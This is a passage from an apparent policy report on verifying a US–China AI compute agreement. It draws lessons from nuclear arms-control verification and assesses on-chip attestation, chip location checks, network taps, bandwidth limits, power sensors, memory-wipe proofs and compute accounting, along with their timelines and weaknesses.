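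Britain and Norway also rehearsed inspections. In a 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, Norwegians played the inspectors and were told to understand a storage building, but the hosts withheld its plans and wouldn't explain how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals would work or whether someone could secretly remove material. Fire and explosives rules also restricted them more than they had expected. Such problems are much easier to deal with when they are found in an exercise than after a treaty has taken effect.

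Norway and the United Kingdom also concluded from the initiative that technical solutions designed without a particular treaty in mind may not be easy to use in practice, which is a reason for caution about early research. They still recommended trying general designs in specific scenarios, because this exposes difficulties early.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reported that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier. The host must be sure that the barrier leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that it contains no hidden switch. The inspector may want to check by taking it apart after the measurement, when the host least wants to hand it over. A host that builds the barrier and controls the room could "design a machine that always gives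 you a green light", as Glaser told Princeton Engineering (*Vintage Apple computer system*, 2019).

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and nobody who designed it in the 1970s could have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. In tests with ordinary radioactive sources, the device could detect small differences in radiation within two to three minutes. This approach works only because the calculation is tiny. AI verification often needs far more processing, which is one reason that *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid chips that both sides must trust.

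GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2023 that devices for measuring warheads' radiation might need another five to ten years. It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from the problem itself rather than weak demand, since no government has urgently needed the device. The warhead work suggests that a long head start doesn't guarantee a usable tool, and that if AI verification requires electronics trusted by both sides, researchers should start on those early, because they could take the longest.

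Baker draws a different lesson from nuclear history, which is to start with an incomplete verification system and improve it. The strongest nuclear systems all replaced weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. International inspections of civilian nuclear sites began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The risk is that the early system can miss serious violations. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the rules only after they found out.

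### When better monitoring exposes more secrets

Daley uses the 1963 dispute to warn that improving AI verification could make it less acceptable, because software that is better at spotting a prohibited training run is also better at extracting other information from the same data. A series of signed reports on chip use might show how often a company runs experiments, and patterns of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A verifier could combine these with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when a new model is coming. It could also store the data and reanalyse it years later with better AI.

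Providing less data reduces this risk but leaves the verifier less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use the uncertainty to demand more access, which would expose more secrets. Daley proposes separating evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected country check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. Daley admits that whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

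Seismology doesn't fit this argument well. A seismic station thousands of kilometres away records ground motion and reveals little else about a country, and improvements in detection let the United States ask for fewer on-site inspections. Better monitoring can therefore reduce intrusion if its measurements reveal few other secrets.

Information barriers are a closer match for AI, and they also reveal very little at a time. But an inspector might measure a warhead once, whereas AI monitoring would run continuously. If 50 data centres each reported once a day whether they had complied, the verifier would receive 18,250 reports a year, and the pattern of alarms and interruptions might reveal when a company started a major project. Researchers should therefore test how much information their prototypes leak over months of use, as well as how well they detect cheating.

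### Where the comparison with AI fails

A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for ordinary activity, but a prohibited AI training run uses the same general-purpose chips as permitted work. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI data centre is as visible as a silo, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces at once. The verifier therefore has to look more closely at work that the agreement allows in order to find a violation.

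Nuclear inspectors check that civilian power plants don't divert material to weapons, which gives them some experience relevant to verifying how AI chips are used. However, an operator can switch a chip from inference to training by changing the software, while plutonium can't be turned into something else overnight.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies another difference. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but no comparable method can detect whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to agreements about what AI systems can do or how they behave, but it matters less for agreements about compute, which verifiers can measure.

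Research on AI verification could progress faster than research on warhead verification did, because AI researchers can test their methods on real hardware. British and Norwegian scientists had to practise on a mock bomb, but anyone with enough money can buy AI servers, run openly available models on them and invite others to attack the monitoring equipment.

AI verification research will also need to move faster than the nuclear research did. A one-kiloton explosion produces about the same seismic waves today as it did in 1958, so each improvement in seismology brought researchers closer to a fixed goal. The goal in AI keeps moving because the computation needed to reach a given capability is falling. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, it would fall by a factor of about 75 in the almost four years that separated the start of Vela from the 1963 treaty. An AI verification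 project that took as long might deliver its planned device only after a violator could fit the prohibited training run into a data centre too small for anyone to have monitored.

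## How long would it take to build verification into AI chips?

The most direct way to learn what an AI chip has computed is to build the record-keeping into the chip. Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other method, but they consider the security problems severe. The prover owns the chips, can take some of them apart in a laboratory, and may have help from the companies that supplied them. Solving these problems would take years of research, and the verifier would then have to wait for new chips to replace old ones.

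### How a chip could report its own use

To make a chip's reports reliable, the chip company first stores a secret number, called a private key, in a circuit on the chip during manufacture. The circuit can use the number but never output it. The company also publishes a matching public key. The circuit can sign a message by attaching a code, called a signature, that only the private key could have produced, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the message came from that particular chip.

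That chip might still be running software that reports false information, so it also needs secure boot. When the chip starts up, a small program that nobody can alter checks the next piece of software before running it. Each piece then checks the one after it until the whole system is running. The chip also stores a hash of each piece. If an operator installed software that counted only half of the chip's operations, its hash would not match the approved one.

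Confidential computing extends this protection to the workload by keeping code and data in memory that the operator can't read or change. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it has loaded. The verifier sends a new random number with each request, and the chip has to include it in the signed reply so that the operator can't reuse an old attestation.

The chip could then keep signed records of its work. For example, it could produce one every ten minutes, containing a hash of the running program, a hash of the model's weights, the number of operations and a serial number. The serial numbers would reveal whether a prover had deleted the records of a prohibited run. If record 95 came straight after record 80, the verifier would know that 14 records, covering two hours and 20 minutes, were missing. The verifier could also add up the records from every chip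 in a data centre to see how much of the centre's capacity the declared workloads had used.

Even accurate records can be hard to interpret. Training changes a model's weights, so a verifier might check whether the hash of the weights changed during a job declared as inference. But a prover could leave the declared weights alone and train a second copy elsewhere in the chip's memory. Baker and colleagues list this kind of disguise as an open research problem. The verifier has to confirm which code ran and where in memory the model and data were, even if the prover has hidden both.

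### What existing chips can attest to

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, already offers part of this verification. Its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks that the firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) on its graphics processing units (GPUs) is genuine. A small program on each server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs them, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Customers can run the check daily or on demand. It works on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the previous one, Hopper.

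A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not whether the GPU was used for training or inference. Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on power, temperature and utilisation, but through software on the customer's own server, where a determined state could falsify them. The company that judges the results is also American, which would be a problem for a Chinese verifier checking an American data centre.

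IFP describes future on-chip verification as a more robust version of NVIDIA's existing confidential computing features, so researchers wouldn't have to start from nothing. The gap is still large because confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data from the cloud company that rents out the chip, which has little reason to dissolve the chip's packaging and probe its circuits. A state hiding a training run might do that to many chips. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing. The leading chip companies would then have to adopt these designs, and research funding can't guarantee that they will put someone else's circuit into their most valuable product.

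### Checking where a chip is

A chip with a private key can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 km and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to this radius, even if the chip spent that time computing the signature, so the chip is usually well inside the limit. Using several servers narrows the location to the area where their circles overlap.

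Measuring a chip's response time can locate it precisely enough for some purposes. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away. An operator can make a chip look more distant by delaying its replies, but can't make it look closer, because nothing travels faster than light.

The method is much less useful for telling one building from another. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Even that would require a nearby server and a chip that signs almost instantly, because a signal travels 20 miles and back in about 0.3 milliseconds. Location checks also don't reveal who is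 using a chip, which matters when a company in one country rents chips in another.

Anyone who steals a chip's private key can defeat the location check. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU from Singapore to Shenzhen, extracts its key and copies it to an ordinary computer in Singapore. That computer answers every request on time with a valid signature, so the GPU appears never to have left. The response delay measures the distance to the key, which matches the distance to the chip only if the key can't be extracted. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat protecting the key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks.

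If every chip has a different key, the smuggler has to extract each one separately. That might deter a small smuggling ring, but a state could set up a laboratory to do it in bulk. The chip company's signing key is an even better target, because whoever has it can issue valid certificates for chips that don't exist.

Software for checking location is already in use, so most of the remaining lead time is in making keys hard to extract. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service and said it contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors, according to Converge Digest. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitors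 more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are there. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the software estimates location from server data and communication delays.

For the US–China agreement, location checks would give some assurance that declared chips had not moved to a distant secret site, but would not detect a prohibited training run at the declared site.

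### Chip-security legislation in the United States

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop them being smuggled to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval its supporters needed, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it had not done so by 5 December.

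*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause from the March version of the bill that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Despite the name, periodic audits of the customer's site would qualify, as would location signals. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that operators could move chips before a predictable audit, so inspections should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is reasonable, but the department could choose stricter rules than the bill requires.

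The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is feasible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA did not comment. The company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible, but it is little evidence that tracking could withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

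The bill wouldn't allow anyone to switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Such chips would both check and enforce rules. Baker and colleagues advise caution about combining the two and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could disable another's data centres.

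Export rules could help verification research by creating a large market for secure chips. But the March text calls for techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, so companies could comply without developing anything new. It also covers only exported chips. An agreement between the United States and China would need equivalent features in chips that stay in America and in chips that Chinese companies design.

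### Adding a secure processor

Scher and Thiergart describe several uses for the secure processor in a FlexHEG. It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared workload. It could also control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with, so that a group of chips serving ordinary users couldn't join thousands of others in a training run. The tamper-resistant enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected an attack.

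Snapshots work best at random times. Suppose a prover declares that a chip is only running a finished model, but secretly uses it for training 10% of the time. One random snapshot has a 10% chance of catching the training, and 30 snapshots have about a 96% chance of catching it at least once. The secure processor could keep the snapshots encrypted on site and send the verifier only their hashes, so that the model's weights stay on site and the prover can't alter the snapshots later without being detected. The method depends on recognising training from the contents of memory, which can be hard if the prover disguises the workload.

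Engineers could attach the secure processor to existing servers or design it into new hardware. An attached processor would be ready sooner but may see only the data that passes through the server's connections, while one inside the chip could have direct access to the chip's memory. Baker and colleagues group FlexHEGs with devices outside the chip, but note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

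Scher and Thiergart estimate one to three years for an added processor and the enclosure, and two to five years for new chips, including the time for those chips to spread. They think engineers could design and test one particular FlexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. These estimates date from November 2024, so a fully funded project that began then could have finished testing by now, but IFP still described chip-based verification as immature in August 2026. The estimates are more useful as a guide to how long the work would take once a serious project starts than as predicted dates.

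The enclosure also has to let technicians cool and repair the chip without setting off the tamper response, because AI chips run hot and sometimes fail. Even a low rate of false alarms would be expensive. If each enclosure wrongly destroyed its chip once every 1,000 years on average, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a year. Engineers could reduce the cost by having the enclosure erase the chip's keys instead, which would leave the hardware intact but require an inspector to certify it again.

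### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A feature that exists only in new chips spreads as fast as owners buy those chips. If total computing power is C when the first chips with the feature go on sale, and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches C × g^t after t years. If every new chip has the feature and owners keep all their old ones, the old chips still supply C, which is a g^(−t) share of the total. The share of computing power with the feature is therefore 1 − g^(−t).

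To reach 95%, total computing power has to grow 20-fold, which takes ln 20 / ln g years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate the changeover would take two and a half years. Owners will also scrap some old chips and replace them, which speeds it up:

| Yearly growth in total compute (g) | Years to 95% if owners keep all old chips | Years to 95% if they scrap a fifth of the remaining old chips each year |
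|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 | 11.4 | 6.2 |
| 1 (no growth) | Never | 13.4 |

An agreement that slows the production of AI chips also slows the spread of the features that would verify it. If governments cut the growth of total computing power to 1.3x a year just as secure chips go on sale, coverage would take 11.4 years to reach 95%, assuming owners keep their old chips. If companies instead start selling secure chips two years before the cut, while growth is still 3.3x a year, old chips would supply only about 9% of computing power when the cut begins, and coverage would reach 95% a little over two years later.

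The formula also helps in judging Scher and Thiergart's range of two to five years. At current growth, coverage would reach about 91% after two years of sales, so a two-year timeline leaves almost no time to design the chips. That timeline is plausible only if the feature is nearly ready or the verifier accepts much lower coverage. Five years seems more realistic because it leaves about two and a half years for design, testing and the start of production.

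Coverage of 95% may still not be enough. The old chips' share of computing power falls as new chips are added, but their number stays the same until owners retire them. A country that had a million chips when the changeover began could still have all of those old chips when they supplied only 5% of its computing power. The hypothetical data centre described earlier could run a large job for months with 10,000 chips. A verifier would have to locate the old chips and then inspect them, retrofit them or arrange their destruction.

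The calculation also assumes that every chip company adopts the feature at the same time. If Chinese companies added secure features to their own chips two years after NVIDIA did, the changeover in China would start two years late. NVIDIA was selling licensed H200 chips in China until recently, but these belong to the Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

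More fundamentally, on-chip verification may fail because rival states might never both trust a complex chip. A chip designer working with its government could include a backdoor, a hidden function that, for example, signs false records on command. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" trying to make AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can trust.

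If an American data centre used NVIDIA chips, Chinese verifiers might suspect that the US government had arranged for false records. If a Chinese data centre used the same chips, American verifiers would trust the design more but worry about tampering. The Chinese owners might fear that the chips could leak their secrets or shut down on an order from Washington.

Examining a chip may not reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts electricity. The *System overview* cites researchers who created a working backdoor by changing only the dopants. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so the backdoor was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. The draft also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities"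 in an electronic system. In thirty years of work on information barriers, nuclear researchers had trouble establishing trust in devices far simpler than an AI chip.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. Under their approach, both sides would examine an open design for the security circuits. The verifier would then choose finished chips at random, scan them and check whether the circuits matched the design. Matching a scanned layout to a design is an unsolved research problem, but it is at least a definite task for engineers.

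Random selection would make it risky to put a backdoor in only some of the chips. If a prover tampered with 10,000 chips out of a million, scanning 300 would give about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If a scan recognised the backdoor only one time in ten, the chance of finding it would fall to about 26%, and the verifier would need to scan roughly 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. If the scan couldn't detect the backdoor at all, as might happen with altered dopants, scanning more chips wouldn't help. Random scanning is therefore much better at catching added circuits than the most subtle sabotage.

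A verifier may not need to prove that a backdoor is impossible, because a state that cheats in secret also risks getting caught. The *System overview* stresses that such a state fails if a single attempt is discovered. A backdoor in a million chips would be a risky secret, since an engineer could reveal it or someone with a better microscope could find it years later. That risk would probably deter some governments. But a state could practise the attack in private on identical chips until it worked reliably. If someone found the flaw anyway, the state could call it an ordinary bug, and the verifier would have trouble proving otherwise.

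The *System overview* proposes that each side bring a device it trusts, so that the two sides don't have to agree on one to trust. Both devices would perform the same calculation on the same data, and the result could go to the verifier only if their outputs matched. Otherwise, nothing would leave the building and the two sides would investigate. Both sides would still have to trust some parts, but these would be simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that split a beam of light in two, which are much easier to inspect than a processor. The *System overview* cites an earlier research prototype, SAFER PATH, in which a small trusted component supervises many untrusted processors. That prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it demonstrated the arrangement but didn't test the protection that comes from using hardware made by different parties.

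Cross-checking works well for devices outside the AI chip, because both sides can receive the same data. It doesn't work as well for records made inside the chip, where one company designed everything. Engineers could put two security circuits on the chip, one from each side, but both would depend on what the rest of the chip sent them. A backdoor that sent both circuits the same false data would produce two matching records of a workload that never ran.

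On-chip features are therefore more promising where the verifier trusts the chip's designer, as the US government might when it regulates American companies or checks exported NVIDIA chips. Between rivals, they could catch careless or low-level cheating and would force a determined violator to plan years ahead. Neither side should rely on them alone unless someone finds a much better way to detect backdoors.

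## What could be attached to existing data centres, and how soon?

A verifier that can't trust a rival's chips can measure what goes into and comes out of them. The measuring equipment sits outside the chip, so technicians can add it to existing data centres without waiting for owners to replace their hardware. It can also be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes it easier for both sides to inspect.

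Researchers are working on four main retrofits. Network taps record the data that chips exchange with the outside world or with each other. Bandwidth limits slow data transfer between groups of chips, which hinders training much more than text inference. Power meters and other sensors give clues about the kind of work the chips are doing. Memory challenges test what a machine is storing.

### Network taps

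An operator has to send instructions and data into a data centre and get results out, so taps on all the cables running in and out could record everything that passes between the operator and its chips. The verifier can't be given the recording itself, because it would contain customers' conversations and possibly model weights.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that sends the verifier only hashes. It would work in four steps:

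1. The gateway intercepts the traffic on each outside cable, computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends the hash to the verifier.
2. The prover stores the original traffic.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. If the prover had altered the data, the hash would no longer match.
4. The facility checks whether the data fit the declared workloads, partly by re-running them, and tells the verifier the result without showing it the data.

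The prover also needs to know that the gateway sends only hashes. A glass splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the prover an exact copy of every message. The prover can then compute the same hashes from its own records and compare them with the copied messages.

The gateway also overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, in some cases with random numbers. To generate these, each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two, so that neither side can choose the result alone.

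Nobody has yet tested this design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for one of the 100-gigabit cables common at the edge of a data centre. Dedicated hardware should be much faster, since researchers have already built a device that cleans packets at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, and the parts would cost less than the team's time.

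Much of the equipment is already on sale because stock exchanges and financial regulators need exact records of trades. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 such devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the price of suitable hardware below $10,000 a unit and estimates the upfront cost of taps in three places:

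| Where the taps go | What they could show | Cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cables to the outside world | Instructions, users' requests and the model's outputs | Less than 0.01% |
| Cables to storage | Which models and datasets the chips load, and when they save a model | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical cables between groups of chips | Samples of the numbers that chips exchange during training or inference | About 0.2–1.5% |

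Outside cables are cheap to tap because text needs little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips could produce about 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If each token travels in a 250-byte package, that is less than one gigabit per second. A data centre with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the tapping equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

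At 600 gigabits per second, the prover would have to store about 6.5 million gigabytes of traffic a day. Cankaya thinks this is feasible. However, these figures all depend on how much other traffic enters and leaves a real AI data centre, which *A system overview* lists as an open question.

Taps inside the data centre are harder to build. A splitter diverts some of the light in a cable, which may leave the receiver too little to read the signal reliably. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is investigating whether splitters work at 53 to 112 billion signal pulses per second under realistic conditions. If they do, verifiers could sample the traffic between groups of chips fairly cheaply. If not, verifiers may have to rely on the outside cables. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that a group called Ulyssean built a physical tap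 prototype in 2025 and that Amodo built one in 2026.

Copper cables are a bigger obstacle because a splitter can't copy an electrical signal. A tap would have to read the signal electronically and send it on, or the network switch manufacturer would have to build in a way to copy it. Cankaya expects either method to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. NVIDIA already connects 72 chips with copper in one system and plans to connect 576, so more of the traffic will be out of reach of optical taps.

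Taps could also conflict with security features inside the chips. If traffic is encrypted, the prover can normally store the keys and hand them to the secure facility later. But confidential computing may hide the keys even from the data centre's operator, who could not then show what the recorded traffic contained. Negotiators who wanted to use both taps and confidential computing for verification would need to settle how the keys are handled before companies installed either.

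Finally, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. Inspectors would therefore have to check the building's wiring for other connections between the chips and the outside, and keep watching it, which adds to the work of installing the taps.

### Limits on data flow between chips

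A simpler retrofit measures or limits how much data moves, without recording its contents. It relies on training needing much more communication between copies of a model than inference does. During training, many copies process different data and then have to combine what they have learned, whereas during inference each copy can answer its users without communicating with the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate how much data chips must exchange in training compared with answering users, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each training step requires a group of chips to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes. A ten-second step would need around 134 gigabytes per second in each direction. A group of 72 chips that only answers users needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, or roughly 90,000 times less. With a limit of one megabyte per second, a single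 exchange of training updates would take more than 15 days.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 78 groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and that the verifier would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

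Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. In one comparison, training sent about one gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference averaged about ten kilobytes. They also generated images and short videos to check whether these needed much more data than text. Images came closest to the proposed limit of one megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. The limit also held in a basic test with a training method designed to need less communication.

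The experiment was small, and its monitoring software ran on the operator's own servers, where a state could falsify its output. A limit built into separate hardware would be more reliable. In 2026, Amodo Design built a prototype that uses network cards with their own processors to restrict each tray of chips.

Operators would also need an exception for loading models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so loading it at one megabyte per second would take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own estimate for DeepSeek-R1 exceeds one megabyte per second even for ordinary inference, so negotiators would have to adjust the limit to the size of each group and the models it runs.

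Bandwidth limits suit an agreement that bans large-scale training in certain data centres. They are much less useful if a data centre is allowed to train some models but not others, and they don't show which model is answering users. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less communication, which could make the limits less effective.

### Power meters and other sensors

Chips use more electricity when they are busy, so changes in their power draw can give clues about the work they are doing. In training, thousands of chips tend to alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls together. In inference, power draw depends more on when users send requests. A power meter records no code or data, which makes it one of the least intrusive retrofits.

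Power meters are common, but no established method can identify a workload from their readings when the operator has a reason to mislead the verifier. Scher and Thiergart think identifying workloads this way is likely to be difficult unless inspectors first get temporary access to the code. Even then, new chips, new software or a change in cooling could alter a workload's pattern of power use.

Researchers have made some progress in combining measurements. *A system overview* describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li gave Anthropic's Claude model readings of chips' power, temperature, memory use, clock speed and utilisation. Claude then judged whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. This could save inspectors a lot of time, but some of these readings normally come from the chip or its server. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator would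 need separate sensors, which can't measure everything the chip can report.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to measure a chip's activity when neither the chip nor its server can be trusted. A verifier would give the chip test calculations that require a lot of time, memory or processing power, and use the responses to infer how heavily the chip is loaded. The paper evaluates how well these tests measure load, but does not offer a complete verification system.

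Baker and colleagues would use sensors mainly to estimate how much work a data centre did in total. This is easier than identifying each workload, but the verifier still has to know how much power a declared workload should use on a particular set of chips. They list working this out as an open research problem, along with designing suitable sensors or finding existing ones.

### Memory challenges

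A chip can't run a model without storing its weights somewhere. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a machine for pieces of data it should be storing and measures how quickly it replies. This can help confirm that a declared model is present. If the requested data would fill the machine's whole memory, the challenge can also show that there is no room for anything else.

The second use is a proof of secure erasure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a protocol that gives a verifier evidence that a machine erased its memory while the protocol was running. The verifier has the machine overwrite all its memory with random-looking data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The operator can reload its approved models afterwards.

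These protocols have had little practical testing. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first experiments on real hardware, which used cheap internet-connected devices. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips.

Amodo's method fills the memory without sending all the data over a cable. The verifier sends a short starting value, and the machine uses it to calculate billions of others, each of which depends on earlier ones. When the verifier asks for one of them, the machine has to answer faster than it could recalculate the value. Amodo assumed a time limit of one millisecond, in which the server's main processor could perform about 40,900 of the necessary calculations, so Amodo chose values that would take at least 65,536 to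 rebuild.

On the Raspberry Pi, the program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. On the H200 server, an early version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gigabytes of memory, because it had to calculate around 2,000 values for every one it kept. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made this much faster. Amodo Design now estimates that wiping the working memory of a tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes.

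Disks are much slower. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Amodo plans to test writing to several disks at once and to look at data centre layouts that keep disks apart from the chips.

A 43-minute wipe once a week would use about 0.4% of a chip's time, and a daily wipe about 3%, not counting the time to check the result and reload the models. Many operators could accept that, at least on machines without large disks.

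Another problem is that some memory has to hold the wiping program and the software that runs the chip. Amodo hopes to reduce this to less than one gigabyte. Engineers also need a way to wipe the memory in network switches. The verifier has to be sure that a reply came from the machine under test, but according to *A system overview*, nobody has yet demonstrated a timing test over a data centre network that can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

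### Accounting for a month of computing

Compute accounting combines the evidence from these tools. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, the verifier checks a sample of the entries, and both sides then work out how much of the data centre's capacity the confirmed work used.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, they supply 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirms workloads that account for 6.9 million, then 300,000 chip-hours, or 4.2% of the total, are unexplained. That is enough to keep about 417 chips busy all month, or all 10,000 busy for 30 hours.

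Whether this matters depends on the agreement. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the whole data centre can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. The unexplained part could supply about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, far below a limit of 10^25 FLOP. But the unexplained parts of 23 or 24 similar data centres would together reach the limit in a month. A verifier would therefore have to set a tolerance for the whole country as well as for each site.

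The 4.2% is also an estimate. The verifier can count the chips and hours exactly, but it must estimate how many chip-hours each confirmed workload needed. If its estimate of the total needed could be off by 3% in either direction, the confirmed work might be between about 6.7 and 7.1 million chip-hours, and the unexplained share between 1.3% and 7%. To narrow the range, the verifier needs a good model of how efficiently each workload should run, which is one reason Baker and colleagues want more research on the subject.

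Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Cankaya and colleagues use public data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, or about 144 failures in this example. If each failure took an eight-chip server offline for a day, failures would explain around 28,000 of the 300,000 missing chip-hours. Maintenance and a lack of customers might explain more.

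A power meter could help check a claim that chips were idle. Suppose a busy chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100. If all 10,000 chips were busy all month, they would use 5.04 million kilowatt-hours. If they were idle for the unexplained 300,000 chip-hours, they would use 4.86 million, only 3.6% less. A 1% error in the expected energy use would be equivalent to about 80,000 chip-hours of idling, so the verifier could settle the question with the meter only if they knew quite precisely how much energy the confirmed workloads should have used.

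### How soon could verifiers rely on them?

*A system overview*, also by Cankaya, sets a target of weeks or months for deploying a complete retrofit system. The system would use parts already in production, avoid unvalidated technology and cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) as much as the hardware it monitors. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment, so engineers wouldn't have to invent a perfectly tamper-proof device first.

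Baker and colleagues published a longer list of unfinished work in July 2025:

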